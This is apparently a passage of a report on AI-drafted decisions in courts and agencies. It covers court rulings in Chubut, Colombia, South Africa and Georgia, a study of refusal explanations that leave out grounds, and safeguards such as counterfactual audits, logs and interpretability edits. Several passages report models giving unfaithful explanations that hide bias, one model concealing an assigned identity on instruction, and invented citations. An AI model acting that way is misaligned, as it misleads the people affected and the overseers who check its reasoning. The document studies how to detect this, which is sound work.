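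In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council extended a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It previously covered only providers of high-risk systems, but now also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. An agency could use it to help expose hidden bias by looking for proxies for a protected attribute, which it can't find without knowing the attribute itself. The change permits the agency to look for bias, but doesn't entitle Ms Bakker to the result.

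### What someone needs to contest a decision

To prepare an appeal, Ms Bakker first needs to know that the city used a tool, since otherwise she has no reason to ask about one. She also needs the information the official relied on, such as the medical note that belonged to another Bakker.

The GDPR's ordinary right of access to personal data applies even if a human made the decision. The Court of Justice confirmed in CK's case that this right covers data an organisation has generated about someone, such as a credit profile. Ms Bakker could therefore ask for everything the city holds about her. If the city had recorded the fraud flag in her file, her request might reveal it, unless an exception applied. That wouldn't prove the flag caused the refusal, but her lawyer could then ask whether it did.

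Next, she needs the actual grounds, including every one that would have been enough for a refusal on its own. If the letter gives only one of them, she may spend months disproving it and still lose. She also needs something to check the explanation against, such as the source documents, the instruction to the model or decisions in similar cases. She must receive all of this before the deadline, and whoever hears the appeal must have the power to change the result.

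A short explanation can easily omit some of the grounds for a decision. The Court of Justice wants explanations to be concise and suggests telling people how different data would have changed the result. But for the defendant with a Northside address and two missed court dates, either fact was enough for detention. An official could leave that out and still truthfully tell him that a different address would not have helped.

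### Explanations that lead to a second refusal

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* tested how often language models leave out such grounds. In its main example, a family applies for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone makes it ineligible. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, explained the refusal by citing the assets and the correct regulation, but didn't mention the home. The explanation was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, the housing agency would still refuse it because of the home.

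The study asks whether changing the facts that an explanation cites could turn the refusal into an approval, without changing what the person applied for. An explanation passes if it cites at least one changeable fact from every independent reason for the refusal. The family has two reasons, with no fact in common:

{assets} and {home}

Citing the assets leaves the second reason untouched, so the explanation fails. Now suppose that one rule excluded homeowners with high assets and another excluded homeowners under 60:

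{home, assets} and {home, age}

Citing the home alone would be enough, because selling it would remove both obstacles. But in six of the study's seven sets of rules, almost no refusal with several reasons could be explained by citing a single fact in this way.

The seven sets were simplified versions of real rules on access to computer systems and on food assistance, public housing and student aid. Ordinary software applied them, so the researcher knew every reason for each refusal. Twenty models then wrote explanations from the rules and the application, and a program worked out which ones passed. These are the results for refusals that the sampling had selected for having more than one reason:

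| Models | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Five leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92–99% |
| Four larger open models | 44–97% |
| Eleven smaller open models | 23–70% |

An agency using one of the best models would avoid most of these failures. The models did worse when at least four independent reasons applied, averaging 84%. Letting open models reason before they answered also helped, raising four of them from between 40 and 77% to between 89 and 99%.

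Checking whether the stated reason was true barely helped find the failures. Across all 20 models, explanations that cited a rule that applied were no more likely to pass than the others. When the researcher asked three models to rate whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna distinguished good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly, but one of the other two models was much less reliable. A supervisor who reviews refusal letters should therefore ask what would happen if the applicant acted on the explanation.

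Adding an instruction to name every rule that caused the refusal improved all 14 open models that had passed less than 90% of the time. Their pass rates rose by 14 to 61 percentage points, but their explanations became longer and often cited some irrelevant facts. Telling three small models to explain exactly what the person should change hardly helped. Giving the same three models the full list of reasons from the decision software to put into words worked much better, raising their average pass rate to 95%.

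An explanation can pass the test and still give bad advice. It passes if *some* change to the facts it cites would work, even if it recommends a different change. When the researcher applied the changes that the three small models recommended, the software approved only 17 to 21% of the requests. Models also need access to the rules. Without them, one of the best open models fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on housing. A chatbot is in much the same position when an official asks it to explain a score from a system it can't inspect.

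The figures are not failure rates for real agencies, because the applications were artificial and the study gave every possible combination of facts equal weight. Real applicants may seldom have four grounds against them. A language model also identified the facts that each explanation cited. Its labels led to the same verdict as a human's on 95% of a sample, but only one person checked the sample.

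The study measures whether people can get a different decision by changing their circumstances, which is only part of contesting a decision. A defendant can't undo his earlier arrests, and an applicant may be unable to change her citizenship. In many of the refusals under the three sets of benefit rules, no change within the applicant's power would have helped. She could still argue that the record was wrong or the rule unlawful. To do that, she needs to see the grounds for the refusal, including those she can't change.

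The software in the study also refused people only under its written rules. A model told to name every rule behind Ms Bakker's refusal could list the one about stairs and any others in the city's regulations, but it could not include the official's actual reason unless someone gave it the fraud flag.

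## What have courts done when AI appeared to have written the reasons?

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut, signed a criminal judgment that, unlike Ms Bakker's AI-drafted letter, contained a visible sign of AI drafting. A line in Spanish appeared just above the section on the defence's objections to the evidence: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste."

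Two appeal courts in Chubut have since disagreed about whether that line matters. Courts in Colombia, South Africa and the US state of Georgia have faced related problems. They reached different results mainly because some asked who had made the decision and others asked only whether it was right.

### The leftover line in Esquel

The defendant had received two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat through a window and taking 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. He said he had been working in another town that day, and three witnesses supported him. The case against him depended heavily on footage from cameras near the flat. A police officer who watched it said he recognised the defendant and a car like the one he usually drove. An expert found the images too poor for a full technical comparison but concluded that the man in them looked very much like the defendant.

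The defence objected that it had seen no formal record of how the police had copied the footage, and that the expert's report was dated later than the day announced for the examination. The court rejected both objections in Part IV of its judgment, so the two central pieces of evidence stayed in the case.

The defendant did not mention AI in his appeal. The three judges of the local criminal appeal chamber came across the line when they looked up the reasons he was challenging, and in October 2025 they annulled the judgment and the trial on their own initiative. Each judge explains why in the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025).

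Judge Estefanía thought the trial judge had probably delegated the decision. At the very least he had supervised the tool badly, since he signed the text with the chatbot's line still in it. He had also apparently given the chatbot the names of people in the case. Part IV ended by describing the evidence as valid for an assessment that the trial judge had already carried out, as if he had weighed the evidence first and decided afterwards whether he could use it.

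Judge Zacchino could not tell whether the trial judge had used the chatbot to tidy up his own text or to work out the legal answer. He inferred from the words "without citations" that the trial judge had asked for the sources to be left out, so a reader could no longer check them. Judge Dal Verme compared a passage of unknown origin to a bare assertion, which Chubut's procedural code does not accept as reasoning. He also checked the record of the oral verdict for proper reasons, but the trial judge had said only that he had considered the two objections and found the evidence valid.

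The word "re-edited" slightly favours the innocent reading, because it implies that a version of part IV already existed. But the chatbot may have written that version too, earlier in the same conversation.

Dal Verme also raised the possibility that the chatbot had been given information about the defendant's earlier conviction for a property crime, and that this may have affected its answer on whether the evidence was valid. With the judge's instruction and the same version of the tool, an expert could have run a counterfactual test, making the request with and without the conviction. The chamber had neither, so it could not rule out a bias that the chatbot's answer left unstated, though it had no evidence of one.

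Zacchino pointed out in a footnote one fault that was visible without any of this. Part IV describes the footage as evidence "presented and played", although the prosecutors never played it at the trial. This is a false premise, like the missing date in Ms Haddad's refusal. It is fairly serious because the judge was relying on other people's descriptions of the video. Nobody knows whether the chatbot or the judge made the mistake, and the chamber did not base its annulment on it.

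### What the Superior Court reviewed

The prosecutors complained to the province's highest court, and on 13 March 2026 its five judges revoked the annulment. They sent the case back to the appeal chamber for different judges to decide the defendant's original appeal, which the first three had never reached, so his conviction could still be overturned.

The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* limits an appeal court to examining whether the reasons in a judgment are rational, sufficient and consistent. The court may not examine how the judge arrived at them, because deliberation is secret and the law does not require judges to record the tools they use. A court can annul a judgment only if something has substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or concretely harmed a party. It cannot do so merely because it is unable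 to reconstruct how the judge produced the text. The chamber should therefore have accepted that the reasons belonged to the judge who signed them.

This has considerable merit, because otherwise a losing party could attack any judgment that sounded as if a chatbot had written it, and judges would have to defend their notes and discarded drafts. The chamber had annulled a whole trial without establishing what the chatbot had done.

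But the same ruling requires that human control of AI be real and critical, and that it come before the judgment. An appeal court that may look only at the finished text can hardly find out whether such control took place. The Superior Court's presumption settles who is responsible for the reasons, but it is not evidence that the judge reached his decision because of them. An appeal court that follows this ruling will therefore not consider whether the reasons are faithful.

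The new judges can still catch mistakes in the text. The defence had complained that the prosecutors never showed the footage, so the judges can review the false statement in part IV as an ordinary error, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Rules on drafting

Two months before the conviction, the same Superior Court issued rules on generative AI for its judges and staff. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025* (2025) lets them use AI to draft documents and summarise information. A qualified person must review every result before it enters a case, and a human must make the decision. The rules also require staff to protect confidential data, for example by removing names.

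These rules do not expressly require a judge to disclose AI use in a judgment. Estefanía derived such a duty from the principles of transparency and supervision. The Superior Court did not follow her, and although it confirmed that the rules bind judges, it held that breaking them does not in itself invalidate a judgment. A judge who breaks them may still face discipline, and the chamber had referred this judge's conduct to the Superior Court for that purpose.

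The judiciary of the city of Buenos Aires has gone further than Chubut's by requiring staff to document their use of AI. The requirement is in its 2025 rules, according to *Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026), which compares the Esquel annulment with an earlier ruling from Colombia. Under such a rule, Dal Verme might have been able to examine the instruction given to the AI.

### A Colombian judge who asked ChatGPT

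In the Colombian case, the judge himself had disclosed that he used a chatbot. A mother wanted her son's health insurer to waive its charges for his autism treatment and pay for his transport to therapy. A lower court ruled for her, and in January 2023 a second judge confirmed that decision. He put questions to ChatGPT 3.5 and copied the answers into his judgment.

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, the Corte Constitucional considered whether a judge or an AI system had decided the claim, and concluded that the judge had. In his judgment, he set out his position, the constitutional rules and a precedent with similar facts, then found that the charges were a barrier to the child's care, before announcing that he would consult ChatGPT. The court therefore left the decision valid, although it held that he had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility. It found that he had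 respected privacy because he gave the chatbot no personal data.

The order of the paragraphs is weak evidence of the order of events. Judges arrange a judgment to suit the reader, and a language model asked for a complete judgment would probably also put the law and precedent before the conclusion. The Colombian judge also told the court that he had consulted ChatGPT only after deciding. Giammalva Bonfigli objects that nobody could verify this, and that a judge who knows the test can always claim to have decided first.

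The Esquel judgment might have done quite well under the Colombian test. Before issuing his written reasons, the trial judge announced the conviction in open court and said he considered the disputed evidence valid. The record of a public hearing is better evidence of when a judge decided than the order of paragraphs in a written judgment, but it doesn't rule out that he consulted a chatbot before the hearing.

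As with the Rotterdam draft, the reasons may not be faithful even when the decision came first. This did little harm in Colombia because the judgment identified ChatGPT's answers, and a reader could skip them and still find an argument for the outcome. In Esquel, the argument itself consisted of the chatbot's text, or some unknown part of it.

The Colombian court also reviewed the mother's claim and widened the transport order, which had covered only the boy's therapy sessions. It listed twelve principles for courts that use AI, including verification, human control and a ban on substituting AI for human reasoning. It gave the country's judicial council four months to issue guidance. That October, the council sent all judicial staff the judgment and a short guide to it (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024).

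### False citations under a correct order

In the South African case, a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge, a lawyer who sits temporarily, ordered that the children stay. In a second judgment, he refused the father permission to appeal and ordered that the first ruling apply while the father tried a higher court. The father appealed against that enforcement order. Shortly before the hearing in May 2026, his lawyers pointed out several wrong citations in the second judgment.

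In *FJL v TGO* (2026), the High Court of South Africa set out a table of discrepancies in an acting judge's citations. Lawyers for both parents had agreed on eleven discrepancies, and a senior law librarian had confirmed them, but the table has twelve entries. Only one of the cases, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", did not exist, but the acting judge had cited it in five paragraphs. The other entries concern real cases, mostly with a wrong reference or a quotation from somewhere else.

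The judgment also wrongly recorded that the mother's barrister had supplied some of the references. Even the father's lawyers accepted that she had not. A reader who trusted the judgment would have blamed the barrister for the mistakes.

Two of the three appeal judges declined to discuss AI. They upheld the order because moving the children in the middle of a school year would disrupt their lives, and because the father was wealthy enough to pay. His barrister had conceded that the errors did not make the order void.

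Judge Opperman agreed with the order but wrote a separate opinion. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for the invented case, but made no finding because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond. According to allAfrica, she said she would have held that the father's rights were infringed if she could have concluded that a machine had really made the decision. She sent her opinion to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines lawyers, because it is unclear whether the body that disciplines judges has any power over acting judges.

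Upholding a correct order is reasonable when the appeal judges have examined the matter themselves, as three judges did here in considering where the father's children should be while the litigation continued. But in the same flawed judgment, the acting judge had also refused the father permission to appeal the original ruling, and that dispute was still pending before the Supreme Court of Appeal. The father's lawyers also argued that the acting judge had not properly considered the cases he cited, which would mean that the father's legal arguments did not get a proper hearing the first time.

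### An order drafted by the winning side

In Georgia, three Black former employees of Henry County Schools sued for race discrimination, and the trial judge refused the school district's request to dismiss their claims. CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations* reports that the employees' lawyer drafted the order for the judge to sign, and that it relied on at least one case that did not exist.

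On 10 June 2026 the Georgia Court of Appeals reversed parts of the order. It set aside the ruling on the claims under Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work, and told the trial court to reconsider them under the correct legal standards. The appeals court called it "troubling" that the lawyer had submitted such a draft and "regrettable" that the judge had not noticed the errors. The order contained several other legal mistakes, so the appeal decision does not show that one invented case would have been enough to undo it.

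Even if the citations had been perfect, this arrangement could have produced reasons that differed from the judge's own. The lawyer knew their own arguments and what the judge had said in court, but could only guess what else had persuaded him. The lawyer also had a strong incentive to give the best justification available, which might not be the one the judge had relied on. AI makes such a draft faster to produce and, if nobody checks it, less reliable.

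Sometimes the judge who issued a flawed ruling replaces it. According to Estefanía, the American federal judge Julien Xavier Neals had to issue a new ruling because his first one cited precedents that did not exist. A replacement removes the false citations, but the judge already knows what he decided the first time. If he reaches the same result, the parties will find it hard to tell whether he reconsidered the case or only corrected the citations.

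### Which test a court applies

These cases are too few and too different to support a general rule. Both Estefanía and Opperman looked for earlier decisions about judges who had used AI and found little guidance. The table shows what each court established about the reasons and what it did with the decision.

| Court | What exposed the problem | What the court established about the reasons | What happened to the decision |
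|---|---|---|---|
| Esquel appeal chamber | A chatbot's line left in the text | AI wrote or edited part of them, to an unknown extent | Annulled |
| Chubut Superior Court | The same line | They belong to the judge who signed | Annulment revoked, appeal still to be decided |
| Colombian Constitutional Court | The judge's own disclosure | He decided before he asked ChatGPT | Valid, and widened on the merits |
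| South African High Court | False citations | No finding on AI | Upheld |
| Georgia Court of Appeals | An invented case and other legal errors | One side's lawyer drafted them | Partly reversed, partly set aside |

To find out whether a judge or a machine decided a case, a court needs evidence from outside the judgment. The Esquel chamber had one stray line, and the Colombian court had the judge's word and the layout of his text. Neither is strong enough to settle the question in a disputed case. Opperman had the clearest view of what should follow if a machine had decided, but she found that she could not tell whether one had.

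An appeal court can much more easily check whether the reasons stand on their own, because it has them in front of it. The Chubut Superior Court chose this test, which also fits the European duty to give reasons. The test catches a false statement about a video, but a well-written passage that conceals a bias would pass.

The South African majority asked whether the result was right. The Esquel chamber did not decide for itself whether the evidence was valid, and Zacchino and Dal Verme gave a good reason for this. A convicted defendant has the right to have a second court review the decision against him. If the first answer to his objections doesn't count as a judge's answer, an appeal court that supplies one is deciding the point for the first time, and he loses that review. An extra hearing also mattered more to the man in Esquel, who faced prison, than to the father in South Africa, who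 faced a temporary order about a school.

Disclosure mattered most to the Esquel chamber, which treated the judge's silence about AI as a defect in the reasoning. The Colombian court criticised incomplete transparency but let the decision stand. Since March 2026, judges in Chubut have had little to gain from disclosing AI use. An appeal court has to presume that the reasoning is the judge's own if he doesn't mention a chatbot, while mentioning one gives the losing party something to complain about. Judges may well take more care to delete lines that reveal they used a chatbot.

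### A chatbot and a law clerk

The Esquel chamber also relied on the right to a judge appointed in advance by law. Judges may not delegate the power to judge, still less, in Dal Verme's view, to a private company's software. Giammalva Bonfigli finds this argument incomplete, because clerks in many courts write drafts that a judge then signs, and nobody seriously claims that the clerks have usurped the judge's role.

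He considers three differences between a clerk and a chatbot. A clerk belongs to the court and answers to its disciplinary rules, while a chatbot is an outside product. A clerk has normally read the file. And a judge may supervise a clerk more closely than a chatbot. No single difference settles the matter, since clerks make mistakes, judges can check a chatbot's answer, and some judges sign their clerks' drafts without reading them. But together they make it possible for someone to verify that the judge reviewed the clerk's draft. Private use of a chatbot doesn't allow even that, so he would assess AI drafting by whether anyone can confirm that the judge examined the text critically.

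This is a sensible distinction, but a judge can examine a draft critically and still publish unfaithful reasons. A judge who disliked Vuković could check every fact in a draft, correct the errors and sign it, and the reasons would still not mention the dislike.

Giammalva Bonfigli is also too confident in taking the leftover line as evidence that the Esquel judge exercised no critical control at all. People often miss a stray line in a text they have otherwise read carefully, particularly if they worked on an earlier version. The line proves that the judge used a chatbot and proofread badly. The false statement about the footage is better evidence against the judge, because it suggests that he did not compare the substance of part IV with what happened at the trial.

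### The errors that leave a trace

Estefanía wrote that without the leftover line, the chamber would never have discovered that the judge had used AI. The rest of part IV read like an ordinary rejection of two procedural objections. Giammalva Bonfigli points out that a judge who removes every trace of AI could have delegated just as much as one who leaves a trace.

This also limits what we can learn from the known cases about how common the problem is. The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of AI hallucinations in courts and arbitration. CBS News put its total at more than 1,600 incidents, up from the roughly 850 that Giammalva Bonfigli had cited earlier. The total may have grown partly because more lawyers now check citations. A hallucinated case gets into the database because someone looked it up and couldn't find it, but nobody could compile a similar list of hidden biases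 by reading judgments one at a time.

Better tools will probably make the visible mistakes rarer. A court can automatically check every citation before it issues a judgment, and software could easily search for phrases such as "ready to copy and paste". Both checks are worth having, because people should not lose cases on invented law. But they would leave any bias in the draft and remove the signs that led lawyers and appeal judges to look more closely.

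## Which safeguards can reveal a false explanation?

To expose a hidden ground for a decision, someone has to compare the stated reasons with something outside them, such as the tool's output in similar cases or a note the judge wrote before drafting began. Checking the citations won't expose a hidden ground.

### Rerunning the tool on altered files

A counterfactual test is probably the best way to find a bias that a model's explanation leaves out, and it is cheap. Arcuschin and colleagues spent $5,043 on their whole search, or about $97 for each hidden factor they found. For a new audit with 1,000 files and 100 candidate factors, they estimate that preparing the files would cost $80 to $200 and running each model would cost $10 to $350. Court files are often longer than résumés, so a court would probably pay more.

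Access is a bigger obstacle to an audit than money. The agency that uses the tool can run one, and so can a regulator or an outside expert to whom the agency gives access. A litigant usually can't, because they have neither the tool nor a thousand files to test it on.

Audits miss factors that nobody thinks to test, and they can miss small effects of the factors they do test. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated their search five times on one model's loan decisions. They found a gender effect every time, but an effect of English proficiency only four times. An audit of the tool also can't detect a judge's own prejudice or a date missing from a summary. Even a positive result needs further investigation, since Arcuschin and colleagues describe a detected factor as "a candidate for downstream audit, not as a finding of discrimination".

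Test files can also be too simple to reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to choose job candidates for interview and told them not to discriminate. On simple files, this instruction left almost no racial bias. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap in interview rates for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. An auditor should test a court's tool with the court's own instructions and with files as complex as real ones.

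### Recording the grounds before drafting

In Rotterdam, the people revising the AI draft could compare it only with their memory of the deliberation. A short note would have given them a more reliable record to check it against. Before asking the AI for any text, the judge writes down the result, the facts that led to it and where they are in the file, and the court's system records the time. If the defendant's youth then appears in the draft but not in the note, the judge has to delete the point or record that she now relies on it.

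If the tool also recommends an outcome, the judge should write her first note before she sees the recommendation and a second afterwards. A change between the two notes is good evidence that the recommendation influenced her, though not proof, because she cannot decide the same case again without having seen it.

The notes won't expose a judge who writes a false note or doesn't know what influenced her. The judges who upheld Vuković's conviction could have noted that knowingly helping is enough for guilt and left out his nationality, as they did in their reasons. The official who refused Ms Haddad's claim would have noted the dates, because they really were why the official refused it.

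The judge can use the note when she revises the draft, and an appeal court can use it later. Writing it takes a few minutes per case. Busy judges may ask for the draft first and copy its grounds into the note. The court's system could prevent some of this by blocking drafts until a note exists, though a judge could still use a chatbot on her phone.

### Linking each fact to a page

Linking each factual statement to a page of the file helps catch invented facts and facts about the wrong person. Anyone with the file, including the litigant, can check the links. If Dr Adé's refusal letter had linked her supposed work on robot panels to a page of her application, the officer would have found nothing there to support it.

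The links must lead to the original documents. A link to an AI summary would have confirmed the mistake in Ms Haddad's case. Even a link to the transcript would not have been enough, because the draft said that 14 June was the *only* date she gave for a detention, and a page showing that date cannot prove she gave no other.

Statements containing words such as "only", "never" or "no evidence" therefore need a different check. The official has to search the whole document, which software can make easier. A list of every date in the transcript would have led her to page 9. Such a search would not have helped if the draft had called the account "vague", because that is a judgment about the whole interview.

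Links also can't show that a fact affected the decision. Ms Bakker's letter could have accurately linked the stairs to the doctor's note and still hidden the fraud flag.

### Keeping prompts, drafts and edits

Saved prompts help to show that stated reasons were contrived, and they also show what information the tool had. If Ms Bakker's official had pasted the fraud flag into his prompt, the log would contain it. The edits show which sentences the judge wrote herself, which she corrected and which she left unchanged.

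The log must include the developer's and the court's standing instructions to the model as well as what the judge typed. Arcuschin and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, agree or disagree with political statements while posing as a Democrat or a Republican. The model mentioned its assigned identity in 18 to 89% of the responses they checked, depending on the identity. When they added an instruction to hide the identity, the model never mentioned it, but its answers shifted at least as much as before. Such an instruction is easy to find in a log but might leave no trace in a judgment.

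A log is less useful for detecting an influence that nobody stated in the prompt. If a surname alone shifts the model's recommendation, the prompt will contain only an ordinary case file. An expert can rerun the logged file with a different surname, but only while the developer still offers the same version of the model. Storage is cheap, but keeping confidential files secure and paying someone to read the logs in a dispute cost more.

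### Telling the parties about the tool

A litigant who is told that a court used AI knows to ask about it, though disclosure alone doesn't reveal a false explanation. Disclosure is more useful before the judgment, when she can still object to the tool or correct its summary. In Rotterdam, the parties learned about the AI only once the judgment was final.

A court can disclose two kinds of explanation. A pragmatic explanation describes how the judge used the tool: which version, at what stage, what it produced, whether it changed her first view and how she checked the output. For a drafting tool, it would also identify the AI-written passages and include the prompts. A technical explanation describes how the tool works. It may cover the system in general, including its training data and error rates, or why the details of one case led to a particular output.

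Neither a pragmatic nor a technical explanation requires the judge to reveal her true motives. A pragmatic explanation could tell Ms Bakker that a tool had flagged her address, which she badly needs to know. But the official would be describing his own use of the tool, and he may misjudge how much it influenced him. A technical explanation of one output is often only an approximation, with the faults already described for risk scores.

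Requiring judges to explain the AI tools they use has other drawbacks. Few judges have the training to explain a language model, and a short course won't change that. Pages of technical detail can make it hard for litigants to find the points they need. Explanations may not make judges more careful, because on a hard task people may accept the AI's answer to avoid working through the explanation. The requirement could also shift responsibility for the tool's faults from the company that built it to the judge. More detailed requirements can also lead to more appeals that challenge only the reasons, as has happened in Brazil and Mexico.

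Most of these objections are stronger against technical explanations. The developer could write the general description of the tool once, and the court could publish it after an independent check. Judges would then report only what they did with the tool in each case. Alternatively, reviewers could examine thorough records of how the tool was built and used, and the judge would not be asked for an explanation.

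A duty to disclose AI use also has to overcome the incentive judges in Chubut now have to hide it, since disclosure attracts more appeals than silence. The court's system could remove that incentive by sending the notice whenever a judge opens the tool in a case.

### Secrecy and workload

When the Superior Court in Chubut restored the Esquel judgment, it raised the serious objection that such records would breach the secrecy of deliberation. Judges need to be able to try out a bad argument or change their minds without seeing it raised on appeal. On a panel, one judge's prompts could reveal how another intended to vote. If judges expect the losing party to read everything, they may write bland notes and take their real questions to a private chatbot.

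A court can meet part of this objection by sealing the record. The parties would learn that a tool was used and get the page links. The notes and prompts would stay sealed unless an appeal court saw a specific reason to open them, such as an audit showing that the tool was biased. An independent expert could examine the material and report only what is relevant to the complaint. Some secrecy would still be lost, which seems justified where someone's liberty is at stake but perhaps not in a dispute over a parking fine.

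The workload is easier to estimate. The Home Office's summaries saved officials 23 minutes per case. Suppose that an official spends 5 minutes on her note and opens the page behind each of 12 factual statements, at a minute each:

5 + 12 = 17 minutes

She keeps only 6 of the 23 minutes saved. If the draft also contains three claims that something is missing from the file, and she needs 2 minutes to search for each, she saves no time. An agency could reserve the full procedure for refusals, detentions and other decisions that hurt someone, and check a random sample of the rest. The agency would do better without the tool if it saves time only when nobody checks its output.

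### Changing a model from the inside

An expert with access to a model's internal workings doesn't have to rely on what the model writes. Karvonen and Marks used such access to try to remove racial and gender bias from four open models. As a model processes a text, each layer turns every word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers. A concept such as race often corresponds to a direction in the space these numbers define. To find the direction for race, the researchers compared the average numbers for files that signalled Black candidates with those for files that signalled white candidates.

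Suppose the white candidates' files average 4 along this direction and the Black candidates' files average −2. The midpoint is 1. If a new résumé reads 3.5, the edit moves it to 1 and leaves everything else alone:

new numbers = old numbers − (3.5 − 1) × direction

The researchers made this edit for both race and gender, at every layer and every word. In the realistic hiring tests, gaps of up to 11 points fell to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. The edit also worked when the only hint of race was membership in a college alumni group, even though the researchers had found the direction using a separate set of invented files. General ability declined modestly, with scores on a standard knowledge test falling by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

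This matters because the reasoning text had not revealed the bias. In a separate test of Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model that the researchers could not edit, changing the candidate's apparent race or gender changed the decision on 63 résumés, but the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

The experiment is good evidence that signals associated with race affected the open models' hiring decisions, but the method can't yet prove the grounds of a court decision. The direction may carry things correlated with race, such as the prestige of a college, and Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they can't fully separate these. They tested hiring, with only two racial groups and two genders, and their result is an average over many candidates. Even a perfect edit would show only what influenced the model, so it couldn't establish why a judge who read the output ruled as they did.

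Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, came a little closer to a courtroom. Their models had to convict or acquit a defendant on the strength of something the defendant had said, either in African American or in mainstream white English. The researchers measured racial bias in Saul-7B, a small model trained on legal texts, in several ways:

| How the researchers signalled race | Effect on convictions of Black defendants |
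|---|---|
| Dialect of the statement | +2.9 points |
| Stating the speaker's race | −14.7 points |
| Changing the model's internal numbers, first method | +19.7 |
| Changing the model's internal numbers, second method | +4.6 |

An auditor who changed the input in only one way could have got the direction of the effect wrong. The two internal tests agree on the direction, as they did for conviction rates in the other three models, but their scores differ by a factor of four. The scores measure how steeply the conviction rate rises as the researchers strengthen the racial signal inside the model, not the share of defendants affected. Nobody could convert a score of 19.7 into the effect of race on a real verdict, which a proper court wouldn't base on a snippet of speech alone.

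Other attempts to edit models have had mixed results. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) altered race-related units in three small models that had guessed patients' race wrongly from clinical notes. The most common error disappeared, but in two of the models roughly a fifth to a quarter of the new answers were still not correct. In a medical triage test, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found that suppressing hazard-related concepts disrupted 53% of a model's correct warnings, while suppressing random concepts disrupted 62%. An expert who edits a court's model and sees the recommendation change should therefore also try a random edit of similar size. If that changes the recommendation too, the first edit may simply have damaged the model.

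It is also unclear what the model should do once the information is removed. *LIBERTy* (2026) points out that a researcher can erase a symptom, because a patient may not have it, but that gender has no comparable "absent" state. The information is sometimes relevant, so removing it entirely can harm a model's performance, as *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) warns. For example, a tool that could not register ethnicity could not assess an asylum claim about ethnic persecution.

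### Thirty-five people in a thousand

The invented bail audit found that the tool recommended detention for 35 more people in every 1,000 if they lived in Northside. That finding is enough for a court to stop using the tool or demand a better one, but it can't show someone in detention whether he is one of the 35.

Suppose 1,000 real Northside defendants have files like those in the audit. The tool recommends detaining 460 of them, made up of 400 whom it would also detain at a Southside address and the 60 whose result changes with the address. One of the 460 challenges his detention. With only the audit to go on, the chance that his address made the difference to the recommendation is:

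35 / 460 = 7.6%

If he must prove this on the balance of probabilities, he loses, and so do the other 459, although 35 of them are right.

Now an expert reruns his own file with a Southside address, and the recommendation changes to release. He must be one of the 60. About 25 of those changes were probably chance, so the figure becomes:

35 / 60 = 58%

The man has just enough evidence to win on this point, and running the tool repeatedly could make that evidence much stronger or weaker. Whether he wins therefore depends on whether an expert can use the tool. A court that refuses access should not also require him to prove that the bias affected him personally.

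The court could instead shift the burden of proof. Once an audit shows a bias against a group the detainee belongs to, the state would have to show that the bias made no difference in his case, or have a judge who hasn't seen the recommendation decide again. Rehearing all 460 cases would take about 13 hearings for each person the bias affected. Rerunning the files first would cut the total to 60 hearings, but could miss a few affected people whose results happened not to change. The state can bear this burden more easily than the detainee can because it chose the tool and holds the records.

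The figures concern the tool's recommendations, and some judges would have ordered detention anyway, so the address changed fewer than 35 of the judges' decisions. Shifting the burden also gives agencies a reason to avoid audits, since an agency that never runs one has no results that can be used against it. The law would have to require audits, or let courts draw conclusions against an agency that failed to keep records.

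If the developer claims the tool is a trade secret, a court-appointed expert can run the test. The defendant's lawyer doesn't need to see the code to learn how often the recommendation changes.

### A record of one bail decision

Mr Novak, an invented defendant, lives in Northside. The judge detains him and gives these reasons: "The defendant has missed two court hearings and has no family in the city. No condition of release would ensure that he attends his trial." The court's system has kept this record:

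| Time | Entry | What his lawyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | Judge's first note: release with weekly reporting. Missed hearings on pages 14 and 31, steady job on page 22 | What she intended before she saw any AI output |
| 10:05 | Tool recommends detention. System saves the full input, instructions, version and settings | Whether the result changes with another address |
| 10:15 | Judge's second note: detain, because of the missed hearings | Whether she changed her mind after the recommendation |
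| 10:20 | Tool drafts reasons from the file and the prompt "Draft reasons for detention" | Which grounds the draft added |
| 10:35 | Judge corrects one date and signs | Which of the tool's sentences she left alone |
| 10:40 | System tells both sides that a tool recommended detention and drafted the reasons | Whether there is anything to ask for |

Without the record, Mr Novak could still dispute some of the facts. He knows that his sister lives in the city. If his lawyer has the file, she can see on page 31 that the court sent the notice of the second hearing to his old flat. But he wouldn't know that a tool had recommended detention, that the judge had first meant to release him, or that the sentence about his family came from the draft and was in neither of the judge's notes.

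Mr Novak's lawyer cites the court's audit of the tool, and the appeal court opens the sealed notes and appoints an expert. The expert runs the saved file 50 times with each address. The tool recommends detention 46 times for Northside and 11 times for Southside. So the address strongly affected the recommendation in Mr Novak's case, which an audit of 1,000 other files could not have established.

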